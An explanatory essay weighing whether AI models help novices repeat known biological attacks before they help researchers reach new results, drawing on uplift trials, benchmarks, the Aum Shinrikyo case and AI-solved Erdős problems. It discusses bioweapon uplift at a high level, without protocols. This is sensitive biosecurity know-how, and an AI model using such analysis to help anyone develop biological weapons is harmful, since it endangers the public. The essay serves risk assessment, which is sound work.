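# Repeating known attacks and producing new science: what each demands of an AI model

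## The argument and its premises

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, let people do things they could not do alone. Some of that help is dangerous and some is valuable, and people who work on AI safety want to know which will come first. One argument is that the dangerous help will, because misuse demands less of a model than useful research does.

A model that knew everything the experts know could take a beginner a long way, but it would leave a researcher working on an unsolved problem roughly where she started. Suppose the beginner has never worked in a laboratory and wants to carry out a procedure that specialists have performed for decades. Somebody already knows how to solve any problem the beginner runs into, and a patient expert could probably explain most of it over the phone. Suppose the researcher is an immunologist working on a vaccine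 for a disease that has defeated every candidate so far. She has read the literature, and her colleagues are stuck in the same place, so no expert can give her the answer.

The argument generalises from that contrast:

1. Serious misuse needs only existing expert practice, meaning what trained specialists can already do reliably, whether or not anyone has written all of it down.
2. Useful research needs results beyond the research frontier, the limit of what anyone in a field currently knows or can do.
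3. Models reach existing expert practice before they get past the frontier.

So models make serious misuse possible before they can help with useful research.

In this vocabulary, a known threat is a weapon or attack method that somebody has already developed or described, and a novel threat is one that nobody has yet developed or described. A novice is a person with little or no hands-on training in the field, though under some companies' policies a novice may have a basic technical degree.

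The argument in this form is a reconstruction, since no named author seems to have set out all of it in one place. Its pieces come from people who were writing mostly about weapons and less about research. The nearest thing to a full ordering is *AI and biological risk*, a 2025 forecasting post whose author gave median dates for four kinds of help with biological weapons. The author thought that help for experts with known weapons had already arrived, and that help for novices with known weapons would come in late 2025, help for experts with novel weapons in late 2026, and help for novices with novel weapons in early 2028. Known weapons come before novel ones throughout, as premise 3 requires, but the forecast covers only weapons and gives no date for a vaccine.

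### Where the premises come from

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separated two kinds of AI tool that earlier discussion had tended to lump together. He argued that language models mainly widen access, because they could let more people do what a few can already do. Biological design tools, which developers train on biological data so that they can help design proteins or other agents, mainly raise the ceiling of harm, because they could let skilled groups make something worse than anything seen before. Together, the two kinds of tool could let more people cause this greater harm.

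Sandbrink illustrates the risk from wider access with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Its lead scientist, Seiichi Endo, failed at a key step of the cult's anthrax programme although he had the relevant protocols, and Sandbrink thinks tailored advice and troubleshooting might have helped him succeed. This fits premise 1 well because other people knew what Endo was missing. It also shows that "novice" is hard to define, since Endo held a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink called the risks he described largely speculative, and he did not claim that wider access would come before a higher ceiling. Design tools were already in use when he wrote, though only for proteins with fairly simple functions.

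In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) considers which abilities in a model should oblige its developer to have strong safeguards ready. He calls these abilities tripwires and proposes that each meet five conditions. The ability should connect to a plausible way of causing harm, and cheap, quick safeguards should not be enough to deal with it. The potential damage should be very high, with a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. The description of the ability should be concrete enough to guide the design of a demanding test. Finally, the ability should be one that might emerge relatively soon.

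Because of the last condition, he "mostly sticks" to abilities that at least some humans have, and asks what would happen if a developer could copy a given human expert's cognitive abilities and give a copy to every user. One exception is his tripwire for finding software vulnerabilities, which concerns models that go far beyond human performance. For such cases he wants a measurable quantity, such as a rate of discovery. For chemical and biological weapons he has a "basic" tripwire, where a model advises someone with a college education and no deep expertise as well as a human expert could, and an "advanced" one, where a model raises the programmes of moderately resourced states to the level of a well-funded team of top experts as of 2023. Even the advanced tripwire is defined by what people could already do, although the risk he describes there extends past the state of the art.

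Karnofsky adopted the restriction to keep his list short and avoid pure speculation, and he says that predicting which abilities will appear when is fraught. His paper therefore offers only one well-informed person's working assumption as evidence that models will match expert practice before they surpass it.

In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that models had not yet reached the point of creating completely unknown biological threats. "We are more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with," he said of the successors to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI offered at the time. Axios reported his comments in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

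OpenAI published its own post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the same day. The company wrote that the abilities that drive scientific progress could also help people with minimal expertise to recreate threats, and that its models were already helping scientists to identify which new drugs were most likely to succeed in human trials. Yet it still classed o3 as below the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. By the company's own account, some useful research help arrived before the dangerous help did, which is the reverse of the argument's conclusion. A defender can reply that ranking drug candidates is not the kind of research that premise 2 refers to. The defender may be right, but then "useful research" has to mean something narrower than what researchers find useful.

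### How much harm known methods can do

The word "serious" in Premise 1 is also vague. Karnofsky notes that COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output, and he thinks damage on that scale is plausible from his basic tripwire, which doesn't involve a new kind of weapon. *AI and biological risk* disagrees, forecasting that a known pathogen would almost certainly not cause a widespread pandemic, so mass death by that route would be expensive.

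*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that nobody alive could make a pathogen capable of killing everyone, because the necessary science doesn't exist. A reader replying to the post guessed that states with a modest budget have had that ability for decades. Neither writer can prove much. But if the post is right, premise 1 is false for extinction-level misuse, which needs new discoveries, as the immunologist's work does.

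The same post raises a further difficulty. If AI speeds up biology in general, specialists may soon know things that nobody knows today, and an attacker benefits even if every model refuses to help him. Useful research can therefore turn a novel threat into a known one. The argument treats misuse and research as separate thresholds, but on this account reaching the research threshold brings the misuse threshold closer.

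### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available. The comparison matters because a novice without AI still has a search engine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at the tools of autumn 2023 and pointed out that malicious actors could already get the information and resources to cause biological harm without AI. They might acquire a known agent or develop a new one, and their prior scientific knowledge affects which is more likely.

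Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to measure the gain. An experimenter should test people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model by itself, and people working with the model. Testing the model by itself shows whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on its output. The uplift ratio is then

U = (performance of human with AI) / (performance of human alone),

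so that U = 1 means the model added nothing and U = 5 means that people did five times as well with it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports one such comparison. The researchers recruited people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, gave some of them several leading models, and limited the rest to the internet. The group with models did substantially better, though the tasks were done at a computer. Choosing a baseline will probably get harder, because many novices can already use older models, and a new model will look less important when compared with those than with a search engine.

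If performance is measured as a success rate, an expert who already succeeds half the time can never show an uplift above 2, however good the model is. When the unaided person's success rate is zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. "Novel" there means new to the user. Uplift is therefore infinite both for a novice who learns to do what specialists do every week and for the immunologist who gets the first vaccine that works. Uplift is a useful measure, but it cannot distinguish the two situations that the argument depends on separating.

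### What the user lacks, and whether anyone has it

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad it would be. Almost every actor, whether a state, a laboratory or a criminal group, already has part of the ladder in the form of expertise, money, materials, staff or access, and a model can add some of the missing rungs.

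Let R be everything a task requires, P what the person already has, and M what the model can supply. The person can do the task when M includes everything in R that is missing from P. The model therefore needs to supply only what the person lacks, even if it could not do the whole task itself.

It matters how large that difference is and whether any specialist already has what would fill it. The beginner in the laboratory lacks a great deal, all of which specialists have, while the immunologist may lack a single idea that nobody has yet. Premise 3 depends on which of these is easier for a model to supply, and the answer is far from obvious.

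Even the claim that "somebody has it" leaves open whether a model can give it to someone else. CSIS notes that a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges. Skills raise a similar problem, because they often depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people seldom write down. Sandbrink describes several kinds. A chatbot may be unable to teach muscle memory, such as skilled pipetting, but a good AI laboratory assistant might well pass on small undocumented changes to a protocol and knowledge scattered across several disciplines. The three premises overlook that a model could hold everything the experts can put into words and still fail to make a novice competent.

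Secrecy can make a known threat something close to a research problem for people outside it. Karnofsky mentions the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists fresh from their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Such designs existed, but the physicists had no access to them and had to work one out as if it were new.

### One scale or several

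Premise 3, that a model must reach the edge of human knowledge before it can go beyond it, follows if ability is a single scale, with novices near the bottom, experts higher up and the frontier above them, and if models climb that scale in order. The premise can look like a truism, and human careers do roughly follow that order, since people learn virology before they make discoveries in it.

The dates in *AI and biological risk* illustrate the assumption. It bases its guess of when models could help experts with novel weapons on the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. GPT-5's horizon for 50% success was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. With a doubling every four months or so, it would reach eight hours around April 2026. The horizon for 80% success had historically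 been about a quarter as long, so reliable eight-hour work would take two more doublings, which gives December 2026, the source of the "late 2026" forecast. *AI and biological risk* acknowledges that measurements from other fields are at best very weak proxies for ability in biology. The software part of the forecast, at 50% success, was met early. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Software benchmarks cannot establish whether help with novel biology kept pace.

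There are good reasons to doubt the single scale. Musheno observes in the CSIS paper that as models improve, they do not become more dangerous at the same rate in every field. He says cyber operations have moved fastest because the work is entirely digital and developers can easily check the skills they are training. Both old and new knowledge can be easy or hard to check, so a model might do original work in a field where checking is easy while still struggling to coach a beginner in one where checking is slow. Biological design tools also fit the scale poorly, because they can extend what experts are able to make while giving a beginner almost nothing. Although these tools are specialised and the argument concerns general models, Sandbrink expects that language models tuned on biological data could become the most powerful design tools of all.

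Kevin Esvelt's *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) proposes a series of stages, ordered by how much expertise the user has to bring ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Esvelt's test case was a threat that some experts had already recognised. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, could not reason about it even when an expert who knew of the threat asked the questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could, with that expert's guidance. Later models might help an expert who had not thought of the threat, and eventually an unskilled user. But Esvelt expects gradual change more than distinct steps, different progress on different threats, and models that skip stages. This is much weaker than the strict order that premise 3 needs.

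The order also matters to people who want AI to help with safety research, and some of them hope it runs the other way. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. He is concerned with AI systems taking over, not with a novice misusing them, so the sweet spot could exist even if the argument about misuse were sound. He doubts that it would last long. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses a suggestion for improving the odds by speeding up the skills needed for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, without advancing general capabilities too much. That plan can work only if training can improve those skills at least a little separately from general capabilities.

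## Bringing a novice up to existing expert practice

A model that takes the place of an expert advising a beginner by phone has to provide several kinds of help. It has to find a method that works among the many published ones, some of them outdated, and adapt it to her situation, because she may have a different machine from the one in the instructions or lack one of the materials. It also has to help her plan, since laboratory work takes days and she must start some things long before she needs them. When a result looks odd, it has to help her find out whether she made a mistake and where. Finally, it has to help her learn the manual skills that trainees normally pick up by standing next to somebody.

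Researchers have measured help with information and planning many times, because this takes only a set of questions and some volunteers at computers. Trials that put novices in a real laboratory are expensive, so there are few of them, and all but one have been small or short. A laboratory trial also tests all five kinds of help at once, so when a participant fails, finding out which kind was missing takes extra work.

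### Answers at a desk

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) consists of hard practical questions of the kind virologists ask when an experiment isn't working. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list. One leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. That model could have given a novice the troubleshooting information they would otherwise have needed from an expert.

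But experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details, whereas a beginner might type only "my cells look weird". Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that people often treat such scores as predictions of how much a model will help novices, even though a novice may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer.

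In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, real novices took this test and seven other sets of biology tasks. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without, so that the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long coding task, either with or without models. Overall, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87.

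Experts had taken four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with models outscored them on three. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use models, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Some novices must have rejected correct answers or asked questions in ways that produced worse ones. Refusals probably don't explain the gap, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Novices would often have scored higher by copying the model's answer, which is all a multiple-choice test requires. In a laboratory, they would still have to put the answer into practice.

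### Plans

Trials in which people plan attacks have mostly found that models help novices only a little. In a 2024 study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, had 36 people of varying expertise plan biological attacks on paper. They found no significant difference between people with models and people with only the internet, though the models were public versions that sometimes refused to help. Anthropic reported in 2025 that novices planned somewhat better with its models, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

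There are few results from newer models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial with novices and 2026 models, from which the company concluded that there was no material uplift. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion, and a small trial can easily miss a fairly large effect.

A plan also has to change as results come in. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this on models alone. The study took 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, showed each model what the laboratory knew at the time, and asked it to commit to the next step. Biologists checked the tasks, each of which had 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the other three models met fewer.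 The models interpreted past experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to bring out the right decision, so they seem to have had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it at the right time. A beginner couldn't supply that hint, but following a known procedure should involve fewer such decisions than research does.

Models do much better when the whole job is digital. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents (models that can use tools and carry out many steps on their own) on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading agents already match or exceed human experts. In one demonstration, a small OpenAI model wrote a protocol for joining pieces of DNA and ran it on a laboratory robot, which suggests another way for novices to get around their lack of hands-on skill, at least if they have access to a robot.

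### In the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial so far. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological subjects, so a "novice" here may have read a good deal of biology but had little practical experience. In the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

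The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen people access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

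Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (measuring tiny volumes) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (keeping human cells alive) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
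| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Four people with models did so (5.2%), against five without (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without, so they overestimated both how many people would succeed and how much the models would help. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

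The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made novices a quarter less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances, though the researchers put the probability of some gain at about 85%.

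People with models also completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people with models than without reached the step. That count is less impressive than it sounds, because a person who starts a task is ahead at several steps at once. Still, the models probably helped people begin and get further, even if they rarely got anyone to the end.

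The novices in the desk study used models of the same generation and gained far more. Its interval begins at 2.63, where the laboratory interval ends, but this is a coincidence because the two studies measured different things. Together, they indicate that the ability to answer questions about laboratory work helps much more at a desk than at a bench.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, seemed more encouraging for models but had only ten participants. All were employees with no laboratory experience, and they were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model succeeded on the first attempt, against one of the five without. If the model had made no difference,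 a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time.

After a second attempt, the success totals were four of five with the model and three of five without it, though the paper mentions only one additional success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what a novice could do alone.

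The researchers' observations are the most useful part of the pilot. While designing the study, they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which confidently told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. It could describe roughly how such machines work but not the specific ones on the bench. The version they used in the pilot did not seem to make that mistake, but its answers were so long that people lost time sifting through them.

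### Bad advice or untrained hands

Some people took the Boston result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Olvera had already argued in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill in general comes from hands-on mentorship and not from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this view. But more than half of the people without models managed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge.

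The cloning task is a better test, because part of it happens entirely on a computer. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and the right way to join them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), reviewed the notebooks and the conversations with models to see who had chosen correctly. The original analysis suggested that almost everyone had. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, 56 of those asked for the right ones, and only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from the lab work.

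Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of these chose a method of joining them that couldn't work. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did (41%). Wrong choices therefore stopped 31 people, and problems with hands-on work stopped at most 17. The models had often given the wrong advice on a problem they could have solved without any hands-on work.

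If 41% of all 60 had succeeded, the group with access to models would have had about 25 successes, or 32%, twice what it achieved. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly were presumably better at the rest of the work too. Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

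As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models, and Reflection AI says its own laboratory trials are in their early stages. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

Others doubt that tacit knowledge was ever much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), draw on SecureBio scientists' laboratory experience to argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. Brent and McKelvey, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), make the stronger claim, based on examples, that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The Boston trial is evidence against this for the typical novice using mid-2025 models. It is weaker evidence about a determined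 novice, because students earning an hourly wage and a completion bonus may give up sooner than someone committed to a cause.

The trial also left out much of what a real attempt would involve. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, and the researchers split the procedure into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a project from beginning to end.

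### A chain of steps

Suppose a beginner follows an AI model's advice through a ten-step procedure and gets each step right nine times out of ten. If one bad step ruins the result, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, her chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If she notices half of her mistakes and corrects them in time, the chance that each step ends well rises to 95%, and her chance of success rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

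More generally, let p be the chance of getting a step right, c the share of mistakes that the user catches and corrects, and n the number of steps. Then

P(success) = [p + (1 − p)c]ⁿ.

The chance of success depends heavily on c. With the same advice, an expert who catches nine mistakes out of ten will finish the ten steps about 90% of the time, while a beginner who catches none will finish 35% of the time. To match the expert, that beginner would need advice that is right 99% of the time at every step. Beginners are the least likely to catch mistakes, because they don't know what a good result looks like.

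A novice repeating known work needs reliable answers from a model, even though somebody already knows the answer to every question she will ask. An experienced researcher who gets nine bad suggestions and one good one can throw away the nine, but a novice will probably try whichever comes first.

A model could also do the noticing for her, which would raise c without making her more skilled. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks for this kind of skill. It uses raw laboratory data because, the company says, everyday work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas older tests rely on images that scientists selected for publication. The benchmark tests models by themselves, so it doesn't cover the beginner's part in the conversation, such as taking a usable photograph and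 thinking to ask. In the Boston trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image.

The steps in the trial were not independent. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks predicts that about 2% of people with models and 1.2% of people without them would complete all three, but 5.2% and 6.6% did. This is partly because people had to pass cell culture before they could try virus production, and probably also because the same few people were good at everything. Those few people matter more to misuse risk than the average participant does, and the full sequence is less difficult for them than the multiplied rates suggest.

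Retrying also helps if the mistakes differ. Three independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, give a 73% chance of at least one success. But if the model gives the same wrong advice each time, the third attempt fails for the same reason as the first. The Boston participants had unlimited attempts at each task within the eight weeks, but fewer than one in five completed the cloning.

### Whether experts gain first

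If catching mistakes matters this much, trained people should get more out of a model than novices do. Several people who work on biosecurity therefore argue that researchers have been measuring the wrong group. They reason that a model that can guide a complete beginner through a difficult procedure must already have been helping partly trained people past their particular obstacles for some time, so anyone who waits for a novice to succeed in a trial will get the warning late. This would matter for developers' safety policies, some of which base their thresholds on novices.

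The trials give this view some support. In 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about making biological threats, and gave half of each group a version of GPT-4 that would not refuse. The model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, reports a later trial with 33 biologists at doctoral level. Those with a model averaged 0.64 for their written protocols, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plan was not fully workable. An earlier Anthropic card, for Claude Opus 4.5, reported that experts did 1.97 times as well with the model on a paper exercise in reconstructing a virus.

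These ratios of 1.7 and 2 are smaller than the 4.16 for novices in the desk study, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the tasks were different and ratios tend to be larger for people who start near zero. A novice can also gain more from a model than an expert does and still end up further from being able to do anything dangerous, because she started much further away. In the CSIS comparison of skills to a ladder, the expert is missing one or two rungs. No public study has measured experts' gains in a wet lab. In Esvelt's small trial, trained biologists did slightly worse with models than without, which suggests that training doesn't always protect people from a confident wrong answer.

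People with some relevant training may be a more important group than complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that those with basic university training may gain more from AI because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. It also notes that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines.

The usual reply to the case for watching experts is that novices far outnumber them. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, and 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with doctorates in biology. There would be 1,500 novices with this intention for every such expert, so if half the experts succeeded, novices would be equally dangerous overall if one in 3,000 succeeded. Nobody knows whether the intention is as common among biologists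 as among everyone else, and the calculation leaves out the many people with a first degree. Still, a small gain for novices could matter more than a large one for experts, even if it arrives later.

If experts do gain first, the argument that misuse comes before useful research is somewhat weaker, because the beginner is no longer the right person to compare with the researcher. A model that helps a trained biologist get a known but difficult procedure working can help a colleague who is developing a vaccine with the same sort of problem just as soon.

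### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway also tried to make biological weapons, using known methods. Unlike the students in Boston, it had money, buildings, several years and members with graduate degrees in the sciences. In 1993 it released what was meant to be anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have caught the disease.

Seiichi Endo, the lead scientist who failed although he had the protocols, had graduate training in virology, so he did not obviously lack information or basic laboratory experience. But anthrax is a bacterium, so he is a good example of a trained person from an adjacent field. Sandbrink thinks tailored advice might have helped him. That advice would probably have covered how to fit a written method to his own circumstances and how to notice that the result was wrong. The cult could hardly have asked an outside specialist,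 but it could have consulted a model privately.

The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He needed no one to explain the work to him. Endo's expertise was somewhere in the upper part of the wide range between the Boston students' and that researcher's. Those who worry about experts expect models to matter soonest for people in that upper part.

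A better adviser might not have been enough for Endo either. Weapons programmes have often struggled with organisation and management as well as science, and living organisms behave unpredictably even for experts. A model advising him would also have had to rely on his description of a problem he hadn't spotted.

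## Producing results that no expert yet has

Other people knew how to do the step that defeated Endo, but the immunologist looking for a vaccine has nobody to ask. She has to propose candidates, choose which to test, and verify that one works. Most research that aims at a new result includes these three steps, though seldom in order, because people usually go back and propose something else when a test fails.

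A model may be good at one step and poor at another. Proposing ideas is probably the easiest step, because a model can write down a thousand overnight, and nearly all of them can be wrong as long as someone can pick out the right one. So the ability a model needs depends on how reliably and easily people can check its output.

### Searching and checking

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving an open problem on each attempt. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A perfect check would identify any correct answer among them, so a model that is almost always wrong would still be more likely than not to solve the problem.

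Now suppose that the check passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. On average, 1,000 attempts produce one right answer and about ten wrong answers that pass, so only about 1 accepted answer in 11 is right. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, and f is the share of wrong answers that the check lets through, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / [p + f(1 − p)].

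To get from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11, people could either make the check a hundred times stricter, so that f falls from 1% to 0.01%, or keep the same check and build a model that is right a hundred times as often, about one time in ten. Where a strict check exists, a fairly weak model can therefore do what would otherwise take a very strong one.

Some checks are accurate but slow, which makes it much more important to choose well what to test, and that takes expertise. If the immunologist can test only 20 candidates, and each has one chance in 1,000 of working, she has about a 2% chance of finding a vaccine. If someone with good judgement can pick 20 candidates that each have one chance in 20, her chance rises to 64%.

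Mathematical results are among the easiest to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a collection of unsolved problems whose answers a computer program can test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such problems have a "generator–verifier gap", because the answer is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. Mathematicians can write these proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

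Without Lean, people have to check the proofs themselves. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempt at ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In the second round of First Proof, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. The organisers would have to repeat the review for every new system.

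Pass-or-fail checks also help developers train models, as TechSpot points out, because a model can improve through repeated attempts and corrections.

### What counts as new

Some new results come from combining information people already have. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, asked GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, who had drawn an album of Canadian landscapes in 1808. In 22 minutes the model named a French aristocrat, the vicomte de Chabot. According to Inc. Russia, a vital clue was a footnote in a 2014 dissertation about refugees from the French Revolution. Humphries then requested the archival papers and found a diary entry in which de Chabot described making one of the drawings. The artist had been unknown for two centuries, but the evidence was in archives, and one document was enough to check the answer.

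A new method is worth more than a single result because other people can use it on other problems. Mathematicians who study fluids have long wanted to know whether the equations of fluid motion can "blow up", meaning that the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Scientific American reports that an OpenAI model produced a blowup using an existing method, called forcing, that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

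Occasionally somebody reframes a whole field. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced a set of separate laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations. The equations also implied the existence of waves that nobody had detected, and these waves later made radio possible. The example comes from *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an Asimov Press essay on whether AI could do the same.

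It is often hard to tell whether a result contains a new idea or only recombines existing ones. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to decide whether a proof contains an important new idea.

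### Open problems in mathematics

By the summer of 2026, AI companies had announced several solutions to open problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution", as The Washington Post (2026) reported. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announced their successes but not their failures, so nobody could work out a success rate.

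The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark was a response to this complaint. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In August 2026 Bloom chose the 68 that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open. A person who solved any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help, to write a proof or disproof that passed a Lean check.

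GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while two other OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is modest for an important open problem.

They then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and different settings, which brought the total to five. All the attempts together, including the roughly $20,000 benchmark run, used over $220,000 of computing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the cost of each solution:

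| What the problem is about | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Networks that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
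| Growth rates of networks that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five problems and in none of its 172 attempts on 56 others. The illustration with 1,000 attempts assumed that every attempt had the same small chance of success, which clearly wasn't true here. Running a model again may help very little when it lacks the idea that a problem needs.

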